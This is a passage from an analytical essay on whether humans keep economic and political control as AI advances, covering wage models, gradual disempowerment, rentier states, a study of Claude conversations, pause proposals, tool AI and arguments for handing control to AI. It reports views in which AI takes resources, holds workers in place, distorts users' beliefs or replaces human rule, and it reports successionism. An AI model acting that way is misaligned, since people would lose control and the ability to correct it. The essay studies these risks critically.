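For the next few years, his premise seems right. Reports listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once. Running around the clock, these agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 720 million people with 40-hour weeks, compared with a world workforce of more than three billion. But the same chips could run billions of agents on more efficient open models, and the price of a given level of AI performance has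 fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

That fall in price is a problem for Smith's answer. A patient who could get equally good treatment from an AI would pay a human doctor no more than the cost of the compute that could replace her. Her maximum pay therefore depends on both how valuable compute is and how much of it an appointment needs. Smith explains why compute might become more valuable, but if the amount needed for each appointment fell faster than the value of compute rose, the doctor's maximum pay would still fall.

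*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith by the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, notes that simple examples leave out overhead. An AI may, for instance, finish a job in less time than it takes to explain it to a person. In the cooking example, an hour of human work saves the AI 2.4 minutes. If the AI needed three minutes to find a cook, tell her what to make and check the result, it would do better to cook the meals itself. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss the common comparison of humans beside AI to ants beside humans. People have better things to do than carry crumbs, but they don't hire ants to do it, partly because they have no way to give an ant instructions.

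Newman also thinks people would waste valuable materials. If the ingredients for each meal were worth 10 units and the human spoiled one meal in five, she would waste 4 units an hour, which is the most her work could be worth. Similarly, a patient might refuse a cheap human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a better success rate.

Smith never claimed that good jobs were guaranteed. He accepts that AI could outbid people for energy and land, and when he reposted his essay in 2026, he called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of either. Newman had already objected that this replaces an economic argument with a political one. He is right, and this matters for human control because a law reserving land and energy for people protects them only if they can still make laws and enforce them against whoever wants those resources.

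### Why horses lost their jobs

The United States had at least 20 million horses in the 1910s and fewer than five million by 1960. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived. But they took up city land for stables and people's time for feeding and grooming, and owners kept fewer horses as they found better uses for that land and time.

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok gives reasons why people might do better than horses did. An engine could replace nearly everything a working horse did, while people do many kinds of work and can learn new ones. People can also use new machines to become more productive, which a horse can't. And unlike horses, which never owned the tractors that replaced them, people own the AI and can spend the income from it on things that other people make.

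These differences are real, but all of them could disappear. If AI can do any task, including new ones, it is at least as good a substitute for a person as an engine was for a horse. A better tool raises a person's pay only while a person has to operate it. Ownership does protect people, but it doesn't protect their value as workers, and AIs with legal rights might own themselves.

Tabarrok also argues from history that machines have taken over most of what people did in 1800, yet workers have received roughly 50% to 60% of national income ever since. He attributes the apparent decline in their share in recent decades to poor measurement, since employers now pay more of their workers' income as benefits such as health insurance. But *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) counts benefits as labour income and still reports a fall in the American labour share, from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4%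 in 2019.

His most interesting evidence concerns competition from highly gifted people. Over the past three centuries, population growth and better transport brought millions of them into the same labour market as everyone else, and the pay of less gifted workers rose. The gifted people were better at everything but had too little time to do it all. However, they also needed about as much food and housing as anyone else and took some twenty years to raise, so nobody could quickly turn the resources that supported a labourer into another engineer.

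Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that economists go wrong by treating future AI as ordinary capital, like an injection-moulding machine. A moulding machine makes its operator more productive, but the AI Byrnes describes would resemble labour, because it could found companies, learn trades and operate robots. A growing workforce keeps finding new things to do. Factories could also produce this AI, and like other products it would tend to get cheaper as they made more. Byrnes therefore expects AI systems to build more AI systems and robots, which would build still more. His example of such self-copying is a cyanobacterium, a microbe that can make a complete copy of itself in a day from sunlight and simple materials.

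If Byrnes is right, any shortage of compute would be short-lived. But Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here too, since power stations and chip factories take time to build. Those delays would make Smith's argument hold for longer, perhaps for decades if some step proves very hard to speed up, but not permanently.

### What would happen to wages?

Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but not what the job pays. Charles Dillon made this objection after Krier published his tool, and Krier accepts that people would need other mechanisms to live well. About a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet today, though each of them has a comparative advantage in something. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that the principle doesn't determine how many jobs there are or who receives the gains from trade.

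Matthew Barnett (2025), who also argued for giving AIs legal freedom, sets out a simple case for very low pay in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c, with a + b + c = 1

L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, W is land, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output:

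wage = a · A · L^(a−1) · K^b · W^c

An AI that can replace any worker counts as labour in this formula. With a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, wages fall by about 84% if AI multiplies the supply of labour by 100 and nothing else changes. If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages fall by about 37%, because the amount of land stays the same. A 60% improvement in technology would more than offset that 37% fall.

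Barnett therefore thinks wages could rise for many years. He expects them to fall eventually, because technology can't improve forever and land will remain scarce. Wages used to have a floor. If workers couldn't afford to eat, some died, labour became scarcer, and pay recovered. If AI can replace any worker, wages could instead fall as low as the cost of running an AI. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125. His colleagues at Mechanize share his view of wages but expect most people to be much better off. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that investments and other income will make up for lost pay.

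The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found in 2024 that wages may rise until shortly before they collapse. In their model, tasks complement one another. For example, a factory that automates everything except one repair job can produce far more, so it can pay the repairer very well. Wages can keep rising as long as such tasks remain and investment in machines keeps up with automation. Once machines can do the last task, they can replace people in every task, and wages drop sharply. Smith, who discusses the model, stresses that wages don't drop to zero. In his talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek says that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. It did so in the past because the economy could not grow without human labour.

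Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out the long run in more detail. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work with enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as energy production, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. Restrepo proves that AI eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. This seems to contradict Ricardo's theory, in which countries specialise, but Restrepo explains it with the example of bread and wine. If AI made only bread and people made only wine, the supply of bread would grow with compute and the supply of wine would not. People would end up with plenty of bread and very little wine, so they would want some AI to make wine.

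If all work is a bottleneck, output approaches

Y = A · (Q + Σ CEU(s) · H(s))

Q is the total supply of compute, and A is now the output per unit of compute. H(s) is the number of people with skill s, and CEU(s) is the compute needed to replace one of them at the task where they save the most compute. A worker's wage is A · CEU(s), the value of the compute her work saves. The human cook does best to stay in the kitchen, where an hour of her work saves 2.4 minutes of AI time, compared with 0.6 minutes in research. Her wage is therefore 4 units, the same upper limit as before. Humans may still do all the supplementary work, but it pays less than having an AI do it would cost.

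As computing power grows, the share of total income that people earn shrinks toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10^26 of total computing power.

Restrepo also finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they earned less, some of them could move to a zone without AI and produce as much as people did before, so employers would have to match that to keep them. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if production needs scarce inputs other than compute and human skill, such as land, because people in the zone would have to compete with AI for them. Similarly, the cook could live on her own farm without selling anything to an AI, but she couldn't pay the rent on someone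 else's. Restrepo replies that people own the land too, so their wages and rents together would still rise, but that is little help to a worker who owns no land.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy with no automation. It is much less clear that workers would gain by moving from today's partly automated economy to a fully automated one. They also worry that the owners of AI could become politically powerful enough to stop paying workers the value their work adds.

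In the models of 2026, workers fare better under partial automation than under full automation. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with AI when the relative costs of workers and AI change. More AI reduces labour's share of income if the elasticity is above 1, but reduces wages only if it is above about 3. *Resolving the automation paradox* likewise estimates that further automation would raise average wages in the United States while reducing labour's share. But an AI that could do everything a person can would be a nearly perfect substitute for workers, with an elasticity far above 3.

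Jobs could also last until AI can do nearly every task, then disappear quickly. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats a job as a bundle of tasks. Suppose each job has ten tasks and employs a person as long as at least one task needs a human. If AI can do 90% of tasks, chosen at random, about 65% of jobs still need someone. At 99%, only about 10% do, and at 99.9%, about 1%. People in the last jobs might earn a great deal while total labour income collapsed. Restrepo expects something similar in art and sport, where a preference for human performers could support rising pay for a few.

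Cheap goods would help people on low wages, but might not help them pay rent. According to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), the price of scarce things such as land rises when automation reduces people's total spending on automated goods. If software and furniture become so cheap that families spend less on them overall, every family can offer more for a house. Rents can fall if families instead buy so many more of these goods that their total spending on them rises.

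*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that people might keep the job of checking AI's work. It argues that an economy full of unchecked AI agents would produce work that looks valuable but does hidden damage, so the cost of human verification would limit growth. This is the most attractive way for people to stay needed, since a person who can reject an AI's work has some control as well as a salary. But the checker has to be able to tell good work from bad, and in the oversight experiments, people who used an AI assistant became less likely to notice when the AI was wrong. A firm wouldn't need the judgement of a checker who missed such errors, though it might keep her because the law required her signature.

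### Being needed and having power

Ricardo's argument also assumes that each side can refuse to trade and keep what it has. If Portugal offered too little wine, England could make its own, but horses had no such choice. Ricardo's law shows only that both sides are better off trading than not trading. A party strong enough to take what it wants may gain more by taking it. Europeans gained from trading with Native Americans, but often wanted their land more than anything Native Americans could sell them.

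Yudkowsky applies this to sunlight in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He argues that a superintelligence wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight merely because that is less than a two-billionth of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give someone $77 merely because he can afford it. People could buy the sunlight only if they used it to produce something the AI valued more than what it could make with the same light, and Yudkowsky thinks that would be an odd coincidence.

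He accepts that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could easily leave the gap, but its reason wouldn't be that it needed their work.

Even if AIs traded with people and paid them well, those people would not be in charge. The hotel in the earlier example needs a cook every day, but the cook doesn't decide whether to add a wing or close for the winter. She can threaten to leave unless she gets better pay or hours, but the threat works only if she is hard to replace and her employer can't force her to stay.

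The Black Death made labour scarce across much of Europe in the fourteenth century. In England, wages rose despite a law of 1351 meant to hold them down, and serfdom gradually disappeared. In much of eastern Europe, lords who were short of workers later used their power to tie peasants more tightly to the land. A superintelligence that needed human labour might likewise use its power to stop workers from leaving.

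Even workers who can strike may lose. In August 1981, some 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work kept much of the traffic moving. Although the strikers' work was essential, the government managed without them long enough to train replacements.

In the cooking example, a strike sets back the AI's research while it buys meals for 1 unit each, because it has to give up 4 units of research to cook two meals that it used to buy for 2. In Restrepo's long run, the wage has risen to 4 units, so the AI loses nothing when a cook walks out. She earns more than before but has no bargaining power. Restrepo similarly argues that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his AGI economy their absence would hardly affect living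 standards.

People would have more bargaining power while AI still depended on them to run power stations, mine metals and build chip factories. Robots lag behind software, so this period could last for years. Workers could use that power only if they acted together and had enough savings or outside support to go without pay. An AI that needed only ten thousand technicians could make them all rich to keep them working, and the other eight billion people would have no work to withhold.

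## Could humans lose control without any AI seizing it?

Whole populations might lose their bargaining power with companies and governments that no longer need them, just as a cook whom nobody needs can't bargain over her pay. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence this way even if AI improved slowly, no system plotted against anyone, and every system did what its user asked.

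Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. People partly steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or refusing to buy. But the systems also can't run without people, so those that treat people too badly tend to fail. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He and his colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

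### An economy without workers

Someone in a rich country can buy coffee almost anywhere because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody pays her to work. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending equals about 70% of American output, and wages equal about 60%. If AI did the work, people would lose their wages and have less to spend unless investments or the government made up the difference. Producers would then cater to whoever had money, such as the companies that run AI, and perhaps eventually AI systems that bought things for themselves.

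Managers don't have to dislike people to replace them with AI. They can copy an AI in minutes, and they pay no payroll tax or minimum wage for it. Students and employers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which leaves fewer people able to compete with it. Duvenaud thinks using a human surgeon would eventually look as reckless as letting a child operate.

Competition would shift much of the control to AI even if most managers resisted. Suppose that firms which let AI make all their decisions start with 10% of a market, and their sales grow 10% a year relative to everyone else's. After 30 years they would have about two thirds of the market, even if no manager at the other firms changed her mind.

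People might be richer than they are now throughout this process, and fast growth could hide how little of it they were directing.

### Culture that spreads without people

Kulveit and colleagues treat songs, recipes, customs and beliefs as things that compete to spread. Some help the people who adopt them and others exploit them, but even the harmful ones have needed living people to carry them, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on their paper, singles this out as a great point, because this limit would no longer apply once AI had made human labour obsolete.

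AI systems can already write and recommend material, and as agents they increasingly read it too. An early example of material spreading through AI systems is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies would adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because AI models reproduced it easily.

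Tom Davidson objects that people would remain the main customers for culture as long as they had most of the money. Duvenaud accepts that somebody would keep making films and music for them, but expects this to become a small part of a much larger machine culture. Kulveit and colleagues compare humans' position to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is flourishing while they have little influence over the countries they live in. Davidson's objection seems right for the early stages. The cultural argument is the most speculative of the three and depends heavily on people having already lost their economic power.

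### A state that needs neither taxpayers nor soldiers

Governments have needed people to pay taxes, fight and carry out orders. Duvenaud cites the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account of why Prussia began to educate its population in the 1700s. Armies with muskets needed better-trained men than armies of knights and peasants did, so the elite, who disliked the idea, had to educate people to compete. If this account is right, military competition could also push rulers to stop investing in ordinary people if armies no longer need them.

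Duvenaud sees small signs of this dependence in Canada. In the summer of 2025, New Brunswick banned people from walking in the woods because of the fire risk but let industrial work there continue. During the pandemic, truckers who objected to a vaccine rule blocked the capital for weeks with their lorries. He points out that people won't have lorries to protest with once the lorries drive themselves.

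A hypothetical democracy shows how the three systems could weaken one another. It raises half its revenue from taxes on pay, but AI takes over most of the work, and within twenty years those taxes provide only a twentieth of revenue. The government taxes the AI companies instead and pays every adult an allowance. Nobody goes hungry, and the ministers mean well. But voters, who used to help fund the state, now depend on it for income. They can no longer put pressure on the government by threatening to stop work, whereas the AI companies can threaten to move abroad.

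The army replaces most of its soldiers with drones because a neighbouring country has done so. Some years later, while parliament still meets and officials still count the votes honestly, a new government halves the allowance in one region, and people there march in protest. Soldiers from the region might have refused to clear the streets, but drones have replaced most of them. A month-long general strike would once have cut the year's output by about 5%, because workers produced 60% of it. They now produce 1%, so the same strike would cut output by less than 0.1%. Most people elsewhere learn about the march from AI assistants, whose makers want the government's goodwill.

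Trying to repair one system can put more strain on another. The allowance in this example gives people an income but makes them dependent on the state. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government with the power to protect citizens from manipulative AI content would also have power over what people hear. Giving voters a more direct say would help only if that content had not already shaped what they wanted. Duvenaud thinks the process would probably end with something quicker, such as a coup, after people had lost the means to resist one.

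But the voters in the example could still vote out the government that cut their allowance, so the argument is incomplete without a reason why they wouldn't. Retired people in today's democracies neither work nor fight, and governments treat them well largely because they vote. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz agrees with nearly all of the paper but doubts that the link between taxes and representation is crucial, since many people already vote without paying income tax. He puts more weight on people's ability to rebel or refuse to work. That may be the better version of the argument, since pensioners' votes count partly because officials, soldiers and working relatives would object if someone ignored those votes.

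### The intelligence curse

Some countries, known as rentier states, earn much of their income from oil or minerals, with little help from their citizens. Better schools bring such a government little extra revenue, so it has less reason to build them. In *The intelligence curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to have the same weak incentive to invest in people. They also expect humans to control these institutions, at least for a while, so at first most people would lose control to other people.

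Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently autocrats with resource wealth can treat their people. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, have had long-lived autocrats, and later earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to how much rulers fear revolt. A ruler with AI surveillance and drones would have less reason to fear one.

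Norway is the most hopeful case. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, and the country is still a healthy democracy. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those which were already fairly democratic did not. This counts against the idea that rich democracies would inevitably neglect their people. But Norway is only a partial test, because oil supplies about 30% of the state's revenue and Norwegians still do nearly all the other work. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI would keep improving. Drago himself told the Limitless Podcast that the incentives don't guarantee neglect.

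### Kings who kept their crowns

Duvenaud thinks humans could own the AI, which many people expect to keep them safe, and still become the useless heads of a machine economy they didn't understand. He compares them to British kings, who once owned vast estates and had nearly absolute power but became figureheads over the centuries as the important decisions moved to Parliament and other institutions.

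Barnett draws a more cheerful lesson from the aristocrats who declined in the Industrial Revolution, since many went on living well and most other people gained. That is a fair point about income, but the aristocrats still lost power. A deposed ruler's comfort also depends on the people who replace him. The British royal family kept its palaces because Parliament let it, while the Bolsheviks shot the last tsar sixteen months after he abdicated.

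### Would good advice, law or wealth protect people?

If every AI is loyal to its user, people should have excellent advisers to warn them of all this. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope. But he notes that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as Europeans did before the First World War. An honest adviser might even make things worse. It would tell a shopkeeper to replace her staff before her competitors replaced theirs, which would be good advice for her and for each of her competitors. Governments may also refuse to let citizens have an AI that would help them organise an effective protest.

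Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, suggests that AI could make agreements much easier to keep, because rival groups could jointly build a system to enforce them and inspect it beforehand. Duvenaud agrees that coordination will probably improve, but he worries that people will have lost most of their influence by then. Nobody knows which will happen first, and it may depend on whether governments begin negotiating while they still need their citizens.

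Barnett thinks the law could protect people from stronger AIs, as it already protects each individual from everyone else combined. But it does this partly because the people who enforce it are individually weak too and want the same protection. An automated police force would have no such interest of its own.

People could also lose their property without anyone breaking the law. Duvenaud observes that property taxes already push some elderly people out of houses larger than they need, and that many people approve because families can move in. He imagines a family living comfortably on an acre of land in a future where the same land and energy could support millions of digital minds. The neighbours might come to see the family as selfish and tax it accordingly. Ordinary people can also lawfully be excluded from new wealth. In 2025, for example, they could not directly buy shares in Anthropic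 or Elon Musk's xAI because both companies were private.

An economy a thousand times as large as today's could give people everything the world now produces for 0.1% of its output. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't receive such a small share forever, but he worries that nobody would be in a position to promise it. Monkeys that live beside a growing city may be safe if a single government decides to protect their forest. If the city grows one house at a time, each new neighbour has a reason to take a little more of the forest. The danger seems real but not inevitable, since cities do set aside land for parks. Even if people did receive their share forever, they would have safety and comfort but not control.

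### Is this only ordinary competition?

In response to the paper, the economist Tyler Cowen asked when humans had ever been in control. He also thinks rival AIs are more likely to keep one another in check than to combine against people. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, replies that people's decisions have shaped most outcomes, even without coordination, and that people could replace a system that failed them badly enough. He adds that the paper doesn't assume AIs will conspire, since competition between them could just as easily leave people without control.

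Duvenaud partly agrees with Cowen. He describes gradual disempowerment as in a sense business as usual, and gives the example of clickbait, which viewers regret watching and producers would often rather not make. The argument is largely about competition, and AI matters because competition has so far depended on people, which limited how much it could harm them.

Researchers disagree about how harsh competition between states would be. At a 2025 workshop that Duvenaud helped organise, one speaker argued that an arms race takes money from welfare. Another participant answered with a model in which two rival powers keep spending heavily on their citizens. Wiblin doubts that pressure from foreign rivals would force a prime minister to take away people's rights. Kulveit and colleagues have shown how the pressures could add up, but not how strong they are.

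### What people already hand over

No state has yet stopped needing its people, but researchers can study what individuals let AI decide for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three risks: that the AI would distort users' picture of reality, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that depended on their own values.

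Severe cases of each occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The most common, a distorted picture of reality, occurred in 0.076%, which would be 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot that has 100 million. Risks that were moderate or worse appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, a much more common subject. Some users asked what to write to a partner, apparently sent the answer word for word, and came back for the next instruction, sometimes more than a hundred times.

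Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had done things that didn't fit their own values. Some users regretted sending messages Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot.

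Among conversations that users rated, the share with at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also gave these riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

The study has other limits. Its two lead authors worked at Anthropic when they wrote it, the other two had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Anthropic's own model did the rating. More importantly, Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations by consumers, which reveal little about how much companies or ministries delegate to AI. They suggest one possible link, which is that competition would favour the work of people using AI if they produced more than people working alone, even if their work fit human values less well.

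Companies may hand over much more to AI than consumers do. Anthropic estimates that Claude was already leading about a quarter of the company's AI research by August 2026, though people still supervised it.

People can also become attached to a system they don't need. When OpenAI tried to retire its model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users objected that the company relented. Duvenaud takes this as an early sign that people will campaign for resources for AIs, though he grants that these users got what they wanted.

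### How to tell a loss of control from useful help

Kulveit and colleagues list this as an open research question. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how much money it spends unsupervised and how hard laws are to understand. Drago and Laine would watch where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue. They would worry if that share rose towards the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets from oil.

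But most of these numbers would also rise in a future that went well. If AI did 90% of the work and people still made the important choices, its share of the economy would be just as high. Asking people whether they are satisfied wouldn't show whether they were still in control either, given how much users liked the conversations that put them at risk.

A more informative test would be what happens when people disagree with the AI. Suppose a hospital lets an AI plan its operations. If doctors sometimes overrule it, and the staff could manage without it for a week, the hospital has only delegated a task. If the last doctor to overrule it lost her job for causing delays, and nobody else remembers how to draw up a plan, the hospital has lost control of its operations, even if they run perfectly. Losing a skill is not always a loss of control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors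 who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Losing a skill becomes a loss of control when people need that skill to notice or correct a mistake.

The same test could apply to a country. Duvenaud predicts that politicians will keep promising to put humans back in charge of important decisions, and that voters will keep finding that nothing has changed. He would be wrong if an electorate voted to take AI out of, say, welfare decisions, and officials did it within a couple of years at a bearable cost. If one government after another made the promise and couldn't afford to keep it, voters would have lost control even if elections were free.

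## If control cannot be kept, should humans refuse to build or hand over?

People who doubt that humans could control a superintelligence with aims of its own disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop superintelligence before it exists. Voters might come to wish that nobody had built it if they couldn't take decisions back from AI. Other researchers would allow very capable AI as long as it doesn't act on its own. Some people think humans should let a trustworthy AI rule.

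### Stopping, or at least slowing down

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty that would gather advanced chips into data centres where foreign inspectors could watch them. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 outside this system. That limit is far below the tens of thousands of chips it takes to train a leading model, but research could reduce the number needed. If it cut the number needed for a given result to a third each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years and two in ten. For this reason they would also ban the publication of research into more efficient AI, which may be the hardest part of the proposal for a free country to accept.

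In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a less demanding statement. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Bengio, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. People who expect control to be possible one day could sign too, since the ban would end once both conditions were met.

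The AI Futures Project, whose 2025 report predicted dire outcomes, thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that the group wants to put it off until 2040 so that the world is ready.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, long doubted that even a slowdown was possible. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that powerful AI was inevitable because the method for building it is simple and authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped. By September 2026 he was calling for the ability to slow AI down so that safety research could catch up.

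His worry about cheating has a good precedent. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. But that treaty had no inspectors, and a germ laboratory is much easier to hide than a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. A halt therefore looks enforceable for some years, but less so as fewer chips are needed.

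Supporters of a global pause disagree about what to do before one exists. In November 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticised the demand that AI companies stop alone and that worried employees quit. He wants a pause but doesn't expect one, and if the race goes on, he wants careful people inside the companies. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. (SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness".)

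Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause has a 10% chance of happening, and that humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving with a pause and a 50% chance with a race. The overall chance of survival is then 54%. If mass resignations doubled the chance of a pause but cut the chance of surviving a race by a fifth, to 40%, the overall chance would fall to 50%. But if the chance of surviving a race were only 10% before the resignations, the same effects would raise the overall chance from 18% to about 24%. So people who think a race is nearly hopeless have much more reason to quit.

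### AI that answers but doesn't act

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could use superhuman abilities without building a superhuman agent. Separate AI services would each do one limited job and then stop. For a new hospital, one service might draft layouts, another estimate costs and a third look for faults, and the hospital's board would choose a plan. None would need long-term goals. Developers could also train rival services separately and compare their answers, which would make it harder for one faulty system to mislead everyone.

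Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, is most worried about systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general, and a program that predicts protein shapes is highly intelligent at only one task. Aguirre would allow systems like these and use legal liability and limits on computing power to prevent systems that combine all three. His essay *Keep the Future Human* also distinguishes obedient AI from "sovereign" AI, which acts on its own view of what is good. He doubts that an autonomous agent can stay obedient, because a system that decides more for itself tends to become less predictable and less obedient.

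Bengio's proposal, which he calls Scientist AI, would try to explain the world without wanting to change it. One part would produce theories that fit the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. Bengio would also use it to guard against dangerous agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm by averaging over the theories:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) · P(harm | action, theory)

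For example, an agent in a chemical plant plans to open a valve. Under a theory with a 90% chance of being right, the risk of an explosion is 0.1%, and under a rival theory with a 10% chance, it is 20%. The weighted average is about 2.1%, so a guard with a 1% limit would refuse. A system that used only the more probable theory would have opened the valve.

The usual objection to all three designs is that agents will outcompete tools, as the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Agents can choose which experiments to run and which data to collect, so they learn better, and they don't have to wait for people. If an AI needs one minute to reach a decision and a person needs nine to check it, a firm that skips the check can decide ten times as fast. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the firm that checks needs 9.1 minutes per decision and its rival needs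 0.1, so the rival is 91 times as fast. The advantage is smaller where the work itself is slow, as in building a bridge.

It is also easy to turn a tool into an agent. A customer could ask a Scientist AI which action would most likely double his profits, have a short script carry out the answer, and ask again. He could connect Drexler's services in a similar loop. The companies' move to agents since 2022 suggests that buyers want agents.

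Aguirre wants laws because he doesn't expect the market to choose tools. Banning only general, autonomous AI would leave people most of the technology's benefits, so governments might agree to it more readily than to a complete halt. But it could be harder to enforce. An inspector can count the chips in a building but may not notice that somebody has connected a question-answering system to a bank account.

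### Mothers, guardians and successors

Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, doubts that people could keep a superintelligence submissive. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. A baby's control over its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He thought a caring AI would want to go on caring, much as most mothers wouldn't switch off their feelings for their children. He admitted he didn't know how to build such an AI.

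Hinton's proposal might keep people alive and happy, but it wouldn't leave them in control. A baby's crying can get its mother out of bed, but the baby doesn't decide where the family lives and can't replace her if she neglects it. Mothers also usually prepare their children to run their own lives, whereas people might depend on a superintelligence for ever.

Alexander has written the most detailed defence of handover, the deliberate transfer of ultimate control over society to AI. His Astral Codex Ten post *Against Against Handover* starts with the danger that whoever commands military AI could use it to stage a coup. Even if a president, a speaker and the army chiefs all had to approve each order, they could seize power together. Alexander therefore suggests building military AI that is loyal to democracy itself, which he considers a mild form of handover.

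He calls this "Kemalist AI". The Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic, overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. Each time it returned power to civilians within a few years, but an army that decides for itself when democracy needs rescuing can be wrong, and so could such an AI. An AI that could only refuse illegal orders would be less dangerous than one that could also remove a government.

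Alexander also imagines an election in which one candidate is a perfectly aligned AI, more honest, kinder and more competent than its human rivals, and asks whether the reader would vote for it. In another version, everyone trains a personal AI to negotiate and vote on their behalf, and can override it. This would leave people a good deal of control, provided they used the override. In the most extreme case, people who had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned would ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit.

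Alexander rejects successionism, the view that AI should replace humans even at the expense of their lives or interests. Others welcome it. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession and not resist it. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella compares humanity to a torch carrying a flame that AI might carry much further, to forms of happiness and value that people can't imagine. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) cites an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that calls humans a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer's main system.

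If AI minds could flourish in ways people can't, that would be a reason to want such minds to exist, but not to get rid of people. No one knows whether AI systems experience anything. If they don't, a civilisation of AIs could spread across the galaxy without any happiness in it.

### What people in the industry say they want

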